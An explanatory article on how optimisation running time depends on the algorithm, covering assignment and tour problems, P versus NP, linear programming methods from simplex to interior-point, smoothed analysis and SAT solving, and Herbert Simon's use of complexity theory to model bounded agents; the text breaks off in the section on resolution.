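# How the running time of optimisation depends on the algorithm, and how complexity theory is used to model bounded agents

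## Problems, algorithms and what running time measures

Optimisation means finding the best option, such as the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, the shortest round trip through a list of cities, or the most valuable basket of goods that a budget allows. Computers do much of this work, and they can take anywhere from microseconds to longer than anyone could wait. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, is the study of how much time and memory such tasks require. Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have since used its results to describe bounded agents, which are decision-makers with too little time, memory or program size to compute everything a perfect choice would require.

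In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "find the shortest tour of a given set of cities". An instance is one particular input, such as the 14 largest cities of Germany and the distances between them. An algorithm is a fully specified procedure that turns any instance into an answer, and one problem has many algorithms. Running time is the number of elementary steps, such as additions or comparisons of two numbers, that an algorithm takes on an instance. Machine time is how many seconds those steps take on a given computer.

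### What a stopwatch mixes together

Suppose a computer takes 28 hours to sort a million names. That time depends on the computer, the algorithm and the instance, and the measurement alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

The choice of algorithm can affect running time more than the speed of the computer. A simple sorting method that compares nearly every name with every other needs about n² comparisons for n names, so sorting a million names takes about 10¹² comparisons. At 10 million comparisons a second, this takes about 28 hours. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the two, needs about n log₂ n comparisons. That is about 20 million for the same list, which takes two seconds on the same computer. A computer a thousand times faster would still take 100 seconds with the simple method, fifty times as long as merge sort takes on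 the old computer.

Running time can also differ between instances of the same size. Quicksort, another common method, picks one entry of the list, divides the rest into smaller and larger entries, and repeats this on both parts. Suppose it always picks the first entry. On a list of 1,000 entries that is already in order, it makes 499,500 comparisons, because one of the two parts is empty every time. On a list of the same length in random order, it makes about 11,000 on average.

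Computer scientists therefore describe an algorithm by a function of instance size. Its worst-case running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of a given size. The mathematician Jack Edmonds gave an early version of this definition in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), where he wrote F_A(N) for the least upper bound on the work of applying algorithm A to inputs of size N. Average-case running time is the mean over all instances of a size, and it is defined only once each instance has been given a probability. The quicksort figure of 11,000 assumes that every order of the list is equally likely. For someone who mostly sorts lists that are already nearly in order, the average will be much closer to the worst case.

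### Twenty workers and twenty cities

Counting steps instead of seconds removes the effect of the computer from a comparison of problems, but the count still depends on the algorithm. This dependence alone can reverse a ranking of problems.

In the assignment problem of size n = 20, an employer has 20 workers and 20 jobs, knows what each worker would charge for each job, and wants the cheapest way to give each worker a different job. In the tour problem of the same size, usually called the travelling-salesman problem, a driver wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. The most obvious algorithm for either is exhaustive search, which adds up the charges or distances for every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest total. There are 20! possible assignments, and 19!/2 possible tours, since the starting city makes no difference and each tour has the same length in both directions.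 Both problems also have much better algorithms.

| Problem at n = 20 | Algorithm | Trials or steps | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Exhaustive search | 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years |
| Assignment | Hungarian method | about 20³ = 8,000 | 8 microseconds |
| Tour | Exhaustive search | 19!/2 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 years |
| Tour | Held–Karp | about 20² × 2²⁰ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |

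The assignment problem takes 40 times as many trials as the tour problem under exhaustive search, but the tour problem takes about 50,000 times as many steps as the assignment problem under the better algorithms. These figures are rough, because each trial involves about twenty additions and the step counts leave out constant factors, but the reversal is too large for any plausible correction to remove.

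The Hungarian method finds a cheapest assignment without listing all the possible ones. It keeps a number u(i) for each worker i and a number v(j) for each job j, such that u(i) + v(j) never exceeds the cost c(i, j) of giving job j to worker i. A complete assignment uses every worker and every job exactly once, so its total cost is at least the sum of all the u's and v's. The algorithm raises this lower bound step by step until it finds a complete assignment made only of pairs for which u(i) + v(j) equals c(i, j). The total cost of that assignment equals the lower bound, so no assignment is cheaper. The standard modern version takes n rounds of about n² steps each, or about n³ steps in total.

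Held–Karp, named after Michael Held and Richard Karp, works by remembering partial routes. For each set S of cities and each city j in S, it stores C(S, j), the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits all of S and ends at j. The rule for filling in the table is

C(S, j) = the smallest value, over cities i in S other than j, of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance from i to j. Huge numbers of tours pass through the same cities early on in a different order, and only the shortest of those beginnings can belong to the best tour, so the algorithm throws the rest away. There are about 2ⁿ sets, n possible last cities and n possible cities before the last, hence n² × 2ⁿ steps. That is a hundred million times fewer than exhaustive search at n = 20, and still exponential.

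In the assignment problem, 20! is the number of candidate solutions. It gives the running time only of an algorithm that checks every candidate, so it doesn't measure how hard the problem is. A list of 20 names also has 20! possible orders, but merge sort finds the right one with at most 69 comparisons.

The best choice of algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. For a tour of five cities, exhaustive search needs 12 trials, while the formula for Held–Karp gives 800 steps, so exhaustive search can be the sensible choice even though it is impractical for 20 cities.

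### From one algorithm to all algorithms

Complexity theorists deal with the problem of size by looking at how running time grows as n increases. At n = 60, the Hungarian method takes about 216,000 steps, or a fifth of a millisecond on the machine in the table. Held–Karp takes about 4 × 10²¹ steps, or about 130,000 years. On a machine a thousand times faster, the Hungarian method can handle ten times as many workers in the same time, but Held–Karp can handle only about nine more cities. *The Birth of Polyhedral Combinatorics* (2012) recounts that people working on such problems in the 1950s recognised they would need better algorithms to solve problems of realistic size, even on the fastest computers of the day.

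An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance. Growth of n³ is polynomial, while growth of 2ⁿ is exponential. Edmonds argued for the importance of this distinction when mathematicians mostly cared whether a procedure was finite at all. He wrote that, for practical purposes, the difference between polynomial (he said "algebraic") and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite. He studied matching in general graphs, where any two items may be partners, as when students must share double rooms and will only share with certain others. Trying every possible matching takes exponential time, but Edmonds gave an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than n⁴.

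He then asked whether any algorithm with a given order of growth exists for the problem. Complexity theory removes the dependence on one algorithm in this way. It measures a problem's difficulty by how the worst-case running time of the best possible algorithm grows, including algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. Moore, in *Gardens of Forking Paths*, states the criterion informally: a problem is easy if some algorithm solves it efficiently, and hard if the only recourse is to search methodically through a vast landscape of possible solutions. "Search" has to be read broadly here, because Held–Karp solves the tour problem by a far cleverer method than checking the tours one by one, and its running time still grows exponentially.

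Analysing a single algorithm is enough to establish an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. The Hungarian method solves assignment in n³ steps and Held–Karp finds the best tour in n² × 2ⁿ, so these are upper bounds for the two problems. A lower bound is usually much harder to prove because it must hold for every algorithm, but one can be proved for sorting by comparisons. Each comparison of two names has two outcomes, so it can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that are still possible. Since 20 names have 20! possible orders, no comparison method can guarantee to sort them with fewer than 62 comparisons. Merge sort needs at most 69, which is close to that limit.

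There is usually a wide gap between the running time of the best known algorithm for a problem and the time that any algorithm has been proven to need. Alan Cobham, a founder of complexity theory, opened a lecture in 1964 by asking whether it is harder to multiply than to add. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n steps, and multiplying them by the school method takes about n². But faster ways to multiply exist, and fifty years after the lecture nobody had proved that multiplication must take longer than addition.

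Cobham wanted a theory that did not depend on the machine, but even step counts vary between types of computer. Checking whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards takes a number of steps proportional to n on an idealised machine with two memory tapes, and to n² on one with a single tape. The usual answer is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which holds that all reasonable general-purpose computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, and that the problems feasible in practice are those with a polynomial-time algorithm. If the first part is right, a problem solvable in polynomial time on one such machine is solvable in polynomial time on all of them, and theorists can ignore the difference between n and n².

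Neither part is a theorem. Quantum computers may break the first part, since there is a fast quantum algorithm for splitting a number into its prime factors and nobody knows a fast ordinary one. The second part is false as a strict rule. An algorithm that takes n²⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible but is useless even at n = 2. One that takes 2 to the power of 0.00001n steps needs only about a thousand at n = 1,000,000, yet it counts as infeasible. Edmonds called his criterion rough because the instances anyone would ever consider have a bounded size. He also warned against letting it inhibit practical work, citing the simplex method for linear programming, a widely used algorithm whose order of growth was then an open question.

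The thesis also matters for the study of agents, because the theorems of complexity theory are about idealised machines. To apply them to a person, one must assume that a brain has at most a polynomial speed advantage over such a machine. Most researchers consider this assumption safe, but it is about physics and biology, and complexity theory does not prove it.

### Reductions, P and NP

Because lower bounds are scarce, theorists mostly compare problems with each other, using reductions. A reduction translates one problem into another in polynomial time.

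Suppose we want to know whether a railway network allows a round trip that visits every station exactly once and uses only direct lines. We can turn this into a tour problem by treating the stations as cities and setting the distance between two stations to 1 if a direct line joins them and 2 otherwise. With n stations, the shortest tour has length n if the round trip exists, and at least n + 1 if it does not. Writing down the distances takes about n² steps, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the tour problem would also give us one for the railway problem. The tour problem is therefore at least as hard as the railway problem. In general, to show that a new problem is hard, we translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the other way round.

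P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of these cities of at most 2,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone given such a tour can check its length by adding up its legs. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. The assignment problem, put as the question of whether some assignment stays within a given budget, is in P because the Hungarian method solves it in polynomial time.

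In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that NP contains problems into which every other problem in NP can be translated. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and if it is also in NP it is NP-complete. The railway question is NP-complete, so by the translation above, finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding it would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

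P versus NP is the question of whether such an algorithm exists. Most experts believe that it does not, but nobody has proved this. It was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still unsolved on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI set an unreleased AI system to work on all six, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company then claimed a proof for only one, on the equations of fluid flow.

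Most statements that a problem is "hard" are therefore conditional. "The tour problem is hard" means "if P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of the tour problem in polynomial time". The condition is plausible, because many people have looked for fast algorithms for thousands of NP-hard problems and failed. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it allows running times that grow faster than any fixed power of the input size but slower than exponentially. It also applies only to the problem as a whole. A single list of cities can't be hard in this sense, because there is a trivial algorithm with the answer for that list already stored in it.

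### Settling for less than the best

NP-hardness blocks one particular demand, an exact answer to every instance in polynomial time. Drop the word "exact" and the picture changes.

An approximation guarantee is a proven bound on how far an algorithm's answer can fall short of the best one. For tours, a guarantee of 2 means that on every instance the algorithm returns a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. A simple algorithm achieves this if a direct road is never longer than a detour. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which can be done quickly. It then goes round the whole network, using each road twice and skipping any city already visited. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves roads that still connect every city, so the shortest network cannot be longer than the best tour. The algorithm's tour is therefore at most twice the optimal length,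 and this guarantee holds without computing the optimum. A refinement by Nicos Christofides improves the factor to 1.5.

The condition on detours is essential. Replacing the distance 2 in the railway translation with an enormous number makes any tour that uses even one missing line enormously long. An algorithm with any fixed guarantee would then have to avoid missing lines whenever it could, which would answer the railway question. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. How much it helps to accept an approximate answer therefore depends on the problem, and for some problems it does not help at all in the worst case.

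Many procedures in daily use have no useful guarantee. For example, the heuristic of always driving to the nearest unvisited city often gives a decent tour but does badly on some maps.

### Simon and the bounded agent

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked on economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, did the most to bring these ideas into the study of human choice. He started from the observation that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational".

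Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the given goals within the given conditions and constraints, so the only thing about the agent that matters is its goals. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and requirements determine the right answer, regardless of how the shopper thinks. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Procedural rationality concerns the method used to find the diet, and what counts as a good method depends on what the agent can compute.

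The tour problem was Simon's main case for the second notion. Enumerating the finitely many possible tours would find the shortest one, but no computer can finish the enumeration for any sizeable number of cities. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure can reach with acceptable effort. He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions rather than optimal ones.

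The conclusion is reasonable, but his 1976 argument doesn't establish it. He appealed to the "combinatorial explosion" of alternatives, but the number of alternatives grows even faster in the assignment problem. At n = 20, that problem has 40 times as many alternatives as the tour problem, yet a computer finds the best one in microseconds. A large number of alternatives only makes one algorithm, enumeration, impractical. Showing that an agent must give up on the optimum requires a claim about every algorithm the agent might run.

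In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, a lecture to the American Economic Association, Simon (1978) said that economists had studied the results of choice and neglected the process. They did have theories of search, for example about a car buyer who travels from dealer to dealer, but those theories covered only when the buyer should stop looking, by weighing the cost of another visit against the expected gain. Simon looked to management science and artificial intelligence for theories that compare different ways of searching.

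His example there was integer programming, in which one maximises a quantity under linear constraints and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Algorithms for it compute bounds on how good the solutions in a region could be, and skip the region if its upper bound is below what another region is certain to offer. Until recently, Simon said, researchers had evaluated such algorithms mostly by trying them on sample problems, but complexity theory had begun to answer some of the same questions "in a more systematic way". He reported that integer programming and standard scheduling problems are NP-complete, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does, and he called their intractability a conjecture. He took the result to mean that larger computers or smarter people would not remove the need to approximate. He also saw promise in research on how much easier a problem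 becomes when one asks only for an approximate or good-enough solution. He called accepting an option because it is good enough "satisficing".

Simon is better known today for the phrase "bounded rationality", which covers any departure from perfect optimisation caused by the agent's limits. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that "procedural rationality" sums up Simon's view better, and that Simon used "bounded rationality" mainly to criticise other people's theories. Procedural rationality also seems the better concept for applying complexity theory, because running time is a property of procedures, and we can't tell which procedures an agent can run just from knowing that it has limits.

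Simon's knowledge of the procedures people actually use came from observation, mostly in the laboratory but in a few cases outside it, such as a study of an investment trust officer's choices. According to Simon's summary of the research, expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the tree of possible moves before choosing. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces and stop when a move looks good enough, which no theorem about chess predicts.

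A footnote in the lecture adds another qualification, which later users of complexity theory have not always heeded. Simon noted that most of the theorems concern the worst case, the maximum amount of computation needed for any problem of a given class, and that very few results were available for the expected amount. By "problem" he meant what computer scientists call an instance. The qualification matters for agents because they may face only some of the instances in a class. A driver who plans deliveries in one town meets a narrow range of maps, and a theorem about the worst map of each size does not show whether any of hers is difficult. To apply the theorem to her, someone has to find out which instances she faces.

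## Linear programming: three algorithms for one problem

Linear programming is the problem of making a linear quantity as large as possible under linear constraints. A quantity is linear if it is a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, as a shopping bill is a sum of amounts multiplied by prices. With d variables and n constraints, the task is to choose x₁, …, x_d to make c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d as large as possible while satisfying n inequalities of the form a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d ≤ b. Minimising is the same task with the signs of the c's reversed. For about thirty years the standard algorithm worked well but had no good guarantee on its running time, and the first algorithm that had one turned out to be too slow to use.

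### A diet for thirteen euros

Simon's diet problem is a linear program, whose constraints are minimum amounts of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals and two limits on calories. A small instance has two foods. A packet of beans costs €3 and contains 2 units of protein and 1 of vitamins. A bag of greens costs €2 and contains 1 unit of protein and 3 of vitamins. Each contains 1 unit of calories. With x packets and y bags, the task is to minimise 3x + 2y subject to

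- 2x + y ≥ 8 (protein)
- x + 3y ≥ 9 (vitamins)
- x + y ≤ 10 (calories)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The diets that meet all five constraints form a five-sided region of the plane with corners at (3, 2), (9, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 8). All diets with the same cost lie on one straight line, and cheaper diets lie on parallel lines closer to the origin. If we slide such a line towards the origin, it last touches the region at a corner or along a whole side, including the corners at both ends. So we only need to compare the corners. They cost €13, €27, €30, €20 and €16 respectively, so the cheapest diet is three packets of beans and two bags of greens.

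A short proof also shows that no adequate diet costs less than €13. Multiplying the protein constraint by 7/5 and the vitamin constraint by 1/5, then adding the results, gives 3x + 2y ≥ 13, where 3x + 2y is the bill. These multipliers serve the same purpose as the numbers u(i) and v(j) in the Hungarian method, and the duality theorem guarantees that every linear program with a best solution has such multipliers.

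Comparing all the corners is exhaustive search again. A corner is a point where d of the constraints hold with equality, so with d = 50 foods and 100 constraints, there are about 10²⁹ sets of 50 constraints to check.

### Walking along the edges

The American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which visits only some of the corners. It starts at any corner, follows an edge that improves the objective to the next corner, and repeats until no edge from the current corner improves it. That last corner is optimal because the region has no dents, so if a better point existed anywhere, some edge from that corner would lead to an improvement.

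In the diet instance, suppose the algorithm starts at (10, 0), where the bill is €30. Both edges from this corner lead to cheaper diets. One leads to (9, 0) and then to the best corner, with bills of €30, €27 and €13. The other saves more on the first step but takes one more step overall, passing through (0, 10) and (0, 8) before the best corner, with bills of €30, €20, €16 and €13.

The pivot rule determines which edge the method follows, and each rule gives a different algorithm. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, therefore treat simplex as a class of algorithms. They report that the number of moves has been roughly proportional to the dimensions of the problem ever since the method was first used in early 1948. For 50 foods and 100 constraints, that suggests hundreds of moves rather than 10²⁹.

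### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programs on which Dantzig's original pivot rule does as badly as possible. A version with three variables is to maximise 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃ subject to

- x₁ ≤ 1
- 20x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100
- 200x₁ + 20x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10,000

with no variable below zero. The region is a distorted cube with eight corners. At each corner, three of six quantities are zero: the three variables and the unused parts of the three limits, which we can write s₁, s₂ and s₃. Raising one of these from zero while the other two stay at zero moves along one edge. Dantzig's rule raises whichever quantity adds most to the objective per unit.

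| Corner (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Objective | Raised next | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | x₁ | 100 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 100 | x₂ | 10 |
| (1, 80, 0) | 900 | s₁ | 100 |
| (0, 100, 0) | 1,000 | x₃ | 1 |
| (0, 100, 8,000) | 9,000 | x₁ | 100 |
| (1, 80, 8,200) | 9,100 | s₂ | 10 |
| (1, 0, 9,800) | 9,900 | s₁ | 100 |
| (0, 0, 10,000) | 10,000 | none | – |

The algorithm visits all eight corners, although a single edge joins the first to the last. At the start, raising x₃ increases the objective by only 1 per unit, so the rule ranks it last, but x₃ can rise by 10,000 units and x₁ by only one.

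The first four corners have x₃ = 0, and the algorithm visits them in the same order as in the two-variable version of the problem. It then raises x₃ and goes through the same four positions in reverse. Each further variable doubles the path in this way, so with d variables the algorithm visits all 2ᵈ corners. With 50 variables and a million moves a second, this takes about 36 years.

A rule that picks the edge with the largest total gain would solve the example in one move. But Bach and Huiberts note that, for almost every major pivot rule, researchers have found examples that take exponentially many moves. The simplex method with the best worst-case guarantee is randomised. Its expected number of moves is at most 2 to a power of order √(d log(1 + n/d)), which grows more slowly than 2ᵈ but faster than any polynomial.

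The cube result covers only one pivot rule and one family of instances. It does not show that linear programming is hard, because another algorithm might solve every instance quickly.

### Shrinking a region and crossing the inside

In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan showed that such an algorithm exists. His ellipsoid method determines whether any point satisfies a given list of linear constraints. To find the cheapest diet, one adds a constraint such as "the bill is at most €14" and adjusts the limit to find the lowest bill at which all the constraints can still be met.

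For the diet instance, the algorithm starts with a circle around (5, 5) that passes through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). This circle contains every diet within the calorie limit. The diet at its centre costs €25, which is over the target, so the algorithm cuts the circle along the line of diets that cost €25 and discards the more expensive half. It then draws the smallest ellipse around the remaining half, tests the diet at the centre of that ellipse, and repeats the process. With two variables, each new ellipse has 77% of the area of the one before. The circle has an area of 157, and the diets that meet the target form a triangle with an area of 0.36. After 24 cuts the ellipse would be too small to hold the triangle, so one of the centres must fall inside the triangle before then.

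In higher dimensions the ellipses become ellipsoids and shrink more slowly. With 50 variables, each cut reduces the volume by only about 1%. The algorithm also needs a stopping rule for problems with no solution. If the solutions form a single point, they have no volume, so the algorithm first loosens every constraint slightly. The loosened region is then either empty or has at least a minimum volume that depends on L, the number of bits needed to write down the input. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than this minimum, the algorithm can stop and report that no solution exists. Princeton University's *Linear Programming III*, a set of lecture slides, gives a total of order nd³L arithmetic operations, which is polynomial in the size of the input.

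Narendra Karmarkar, then at Bell Labs, published a third kind of algorithm in 1984. Interior-point methods start inside the region and stay there, approaching the best corner without visiting any others. Most later versions do this with a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary. For the diet instance the algorithm minimises

t(3x + 2y) − ln(2x + y − 8) − ln(x + 3y − 9) − ln(10 − x − y) − ln x − ln y,

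where t is a positive number. When t is small, the logarithms dominate and the minimum lies deep inside the region. As t grows, the bill matters more and the minimum moves along a smooth curve towards (3, 2). The algorithm raises t in stages and uses calculus to correct its position after each one. With five constraints, the bill at the minimum is at most 5/t above the best possible, so t = 500 brings it within one cent. When the remaining gap is small enough, the algorithm can jump to the exact corner. Karmarkar's original version needs of the order of d³·⁵L operations, where d counts the variables in his way of writing the problem.

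### Why simplex stayed in use

Interior-point methods have the best proven worst-case bounds, followed by the ellipsoid method and then simplex. In practice, the ellipsoid method performs far worse than the other two. The Princeton slides add the caveat "Do not implement" to the theorem, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation of the method has performed satisfactorily despite serious attempts.

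In the basic ellipsoid method, each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by the same fraction whether the instance is easy or hard, so the typical running time is close to the worst case. The simplex method is very slow in the worst case but seldom comes near it. Interior-point methods are fast both in the worst case and in practice, where they compete with simplex, though simplex remains one of the most popular choices.

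Researchers took much longer to explain why simplex performs well than to find its bad cases. In the 1970s and 1980s they found that its average running time on random linear programs was polynomial under several definitions of "random". But random linear programs lack the recognisable structure of real ones.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. Suppose an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses a linear program, scaled so that the squares of the numbers in each constraint add up to at most 1. Then add independent random noise to each of those numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed running time is the expected time on the perturbed program, for the adversary's worst choice. It approaches the worst-case time as σ approaches zero, and becomes an average-case time when σ is so large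 that the noise swamps the original numbers. Small values of σ are the interesting ones, because they change only the program's fine detail.

The Klee–Minty cube depends on such fine detail. After scaling, the coefficient of x₃ in the third constraint is about 0.0001, so noise with σ = 0.001 is about ten times as large as the coefficient.

Spielman and Teng proved that a simplex method takes at most about n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰ steps on programs with d variables and n constraints, after perturbations of size σ. Its smoothed running time is therefore polynomial, although its worst-case running time is exponential. For 50 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, the bound is about 10³²⁵ steps, far more than the number of corners, so the theorem does not explain why simplex is fast at that size.

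Their proof uses the shadow vertex rule. The algorithm starts with an objective whose best corner is known and gradually tilts it towards the real objective, moving whenever a different corner becomes the best. The region's projection onto the plane containing the two objectives is a polygon, called its shadow, and the algorithm visits only corners on the shadow's outline. A bound on the number of the shadow's corners therefore gives a bound on the running time.

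In 2023, Huiberts, Lee and Zhang lowered the bound to order σ⁻³ᐟ²d¹³ᐟ⁴(log n)⁷ᐟ⁴ moves, which remained the best until 2025. Bach and Huiberts choose the starting objective at random, which makes the shadow unlikely to lie at an awkward angle to the region, and obtain a bound of order σ⁻¹ᐟ²d¹¹ᐟ⁴(log n)⁷ᐟ⁴. Halving the noise multiplies Spielman and Teng's bound by a billion, Huiberts, Lee and Zhang's by 2.8, and Bach and Huiberts's by 1.4. Bach and Huiberts also construct perturbed programs in which some corners are so far apart that every simplex method needs a number of moves that grows almost as fast as σ⁻¹ᐟ², so the dependence on noise can't improve much further.

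For the example above, the new formula gives several million moves if we ignore constant factors, which is still thousands of times more than the hundreds seen in practice. The noise model is also open to question, because smoothed analysis perturbs every entry. Many entries in a real linear program are zeros that nobody measured, because the variable has nothing to do with the constraint. Bach and Huiberts mention the argument that real data are noisy anyway, which is reasonable for a measured vitamin content but not for these zeros.

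### How much of the speed comes from algorithms

Solving a linear program takes far less machine time than it did in 1948, because both computers and algorithms have improved. Running old and new software on the same machine helps separate the two contributions. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports such a comparison for successive releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. On 1,892 test problems, speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. That compounds to a factor of nearly 700,000, while doubling every two years, the usual figure for hardware, would give about 1,400 over the same period.

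Those test problems were mixed-integer programs, the NP-hard kind that Simon discussed in 1978. Solvers handle them by solving many ordinary linear programs, so the speed-up reflects methods that reduce the work needed as well as faster linear programming. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* describes an almost tenfold jump between two consecutive versions, when the developers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions and keep all the whole-number ones. Much of the underlying theory had been known for years. The testers stopped every run at a time limit, which probably made the older solvers look faster than they were, so the true gain may be larger.

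*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared new and 20-year-old solvers for a problem about logical formulas, running the new solvers on 20-year-old computers and the old solvers on new computers. The new solvers did at least as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), however, cites a broader survey in which only 30 to 43 per cent of algorithms improved faster than hardware on inputs of size one million.

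*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the most recent overall figure, estimating that mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. This figure includes gains from both algorithms and hardware. The paper also reports that solvers are still getting faster by using graphics processors for linear programs.

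### What changed in 1979

When Simon contrasted the diet problem with the tour problem in 1976, the best known algorithms for both had worst-case running times that no polynomial could bound. He was right that people could solve large diet problems and not large tour problems, but his evidence was how well simplex performed in practice. Ranking the problems by proven worst-case running time would not have separated them in the same way. Three years later it would have, because mathematicians had found a polynomial algorithm for the diet problem, though the problem itself had not changed.

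Even before anyone had an algorithm guaranteed to be fast, there was indirect evidence that linear programming itself might be easier. The multipliers 7/5 and 1/5 let anyone check quickly that no diet costs less than €13. Nobody knows a general way to write a similarly short proof that a tour is the shortest possible. If linear programming were NP-hard, such short proofs would exist for tours and for every other problem in NP, which most experts think unlikely.

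### Does the number of digits matter?

The ellipsoid and interior-point bounds both contain L, the length of the input in bits. Changing a price from €3 to €3.0417 increases L, and with it the number of operations the bounds allow. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in n and d alone, however many digits the numbers have. The Hungarian method is strongly polynomial for the assignment problem, which is a special linear program. For decades, one of the main open questions in optimisation was whether such an algorithm exists for all linear programs. As late as October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) treated only particular classes.

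Simplex was an obvious candidate, because the number of corners depends only on n and d. But it can finish in a polynomial number of moves only if a short path along the edges always exists. Under the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the length of the shortest path between any two corners never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. In *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, Bárász and Vempala looked for a method that would not depend on this conjecture, and proved that their approach is efficient on a class of shapes that includes the Klee–Minty cube.

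*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released papers claiming to settle both questions. One refutes the conjecture and the other gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The refutation goes further than the Klee–Minty cube, where a better pivot rule would find a short path. The new shapes have no short path, so no pivot rule can make the textbook simplex method polynomial.

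Huiberts says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this has little bearing on practice. She cites an AI system's estimate that the smallest of the new shapes has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real simplex programs also deliberately shift the constraints by small amounts, so they don't stay exactly on the corners. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), which she co-wrote, had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

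Huiberts had not read the refutation but believed it because it came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. A small core program tests every step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms. Several independently written versions of this core allow cross-checking, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. On 30 November, Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proofs in the release had passed a machine check but that no human had yet verified them. If the algorithm is correct, someone will still have to test whether it is fast enough to use.

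## Satisfiability: instances that are hard for one solver and easy for another

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may come to dinner, and let A, B and C stand for "Ana comes", "Ben comes" and "Carla comes". The host has three conditions:

- A or B (at least one of Ana and Ben comes)
- not A or C (if Ana comes, so does Carla)
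- not B or not C (Ben and Carla do not both come)

Each condition is a clause, a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. A set of clauses is a formula, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables meets every clause. This formula can be satisfied in two ways. Either Ana and Carla come without Ben, or Ben comes alone.

We can turn an optimisation problem into satisfiability by asking whether a value of at least k is possible. Suppose the host wants as many guests as possible. "At least two guests" means that every pair includes someone who comes, so we add the clauses "A or C" and "B or C". Inviting Ana and Carla still satisfies the formula. For "at least three guests" we add A, B and C as separate clauses, and no assignment satisfies the formula, so the maximum is two. If the best value is a whole number between 0 and 1,000,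 ten such questions can find it, because each answer halves the range.

Satisfiability was the first problem that Cook proved NP-complete. Programs called SAT solvers do far better in practice than this suggests. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* reports that solvers used to check hardware and software designs often handle hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds, but can fail on hand-made formulas with only hundreds. Which formulas are hard depends on the solver.

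### Pigeons and parities

Most solvers pick a variable, try a value, work out what follows, and back up when they reach a contradiction. Modern ones also record a new clause that rules out the cause of the contradiction. These steps all amount to repeated use of one rule, called resolution. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", because A is either true or false. If a formula is unsatisfiable, enough resolution steps lead to an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, and those steps prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. A solver of this kind must in effect build such a proof before it can report that a formula is unsatisfiable, so its running time is at least the length of the shortest proof.

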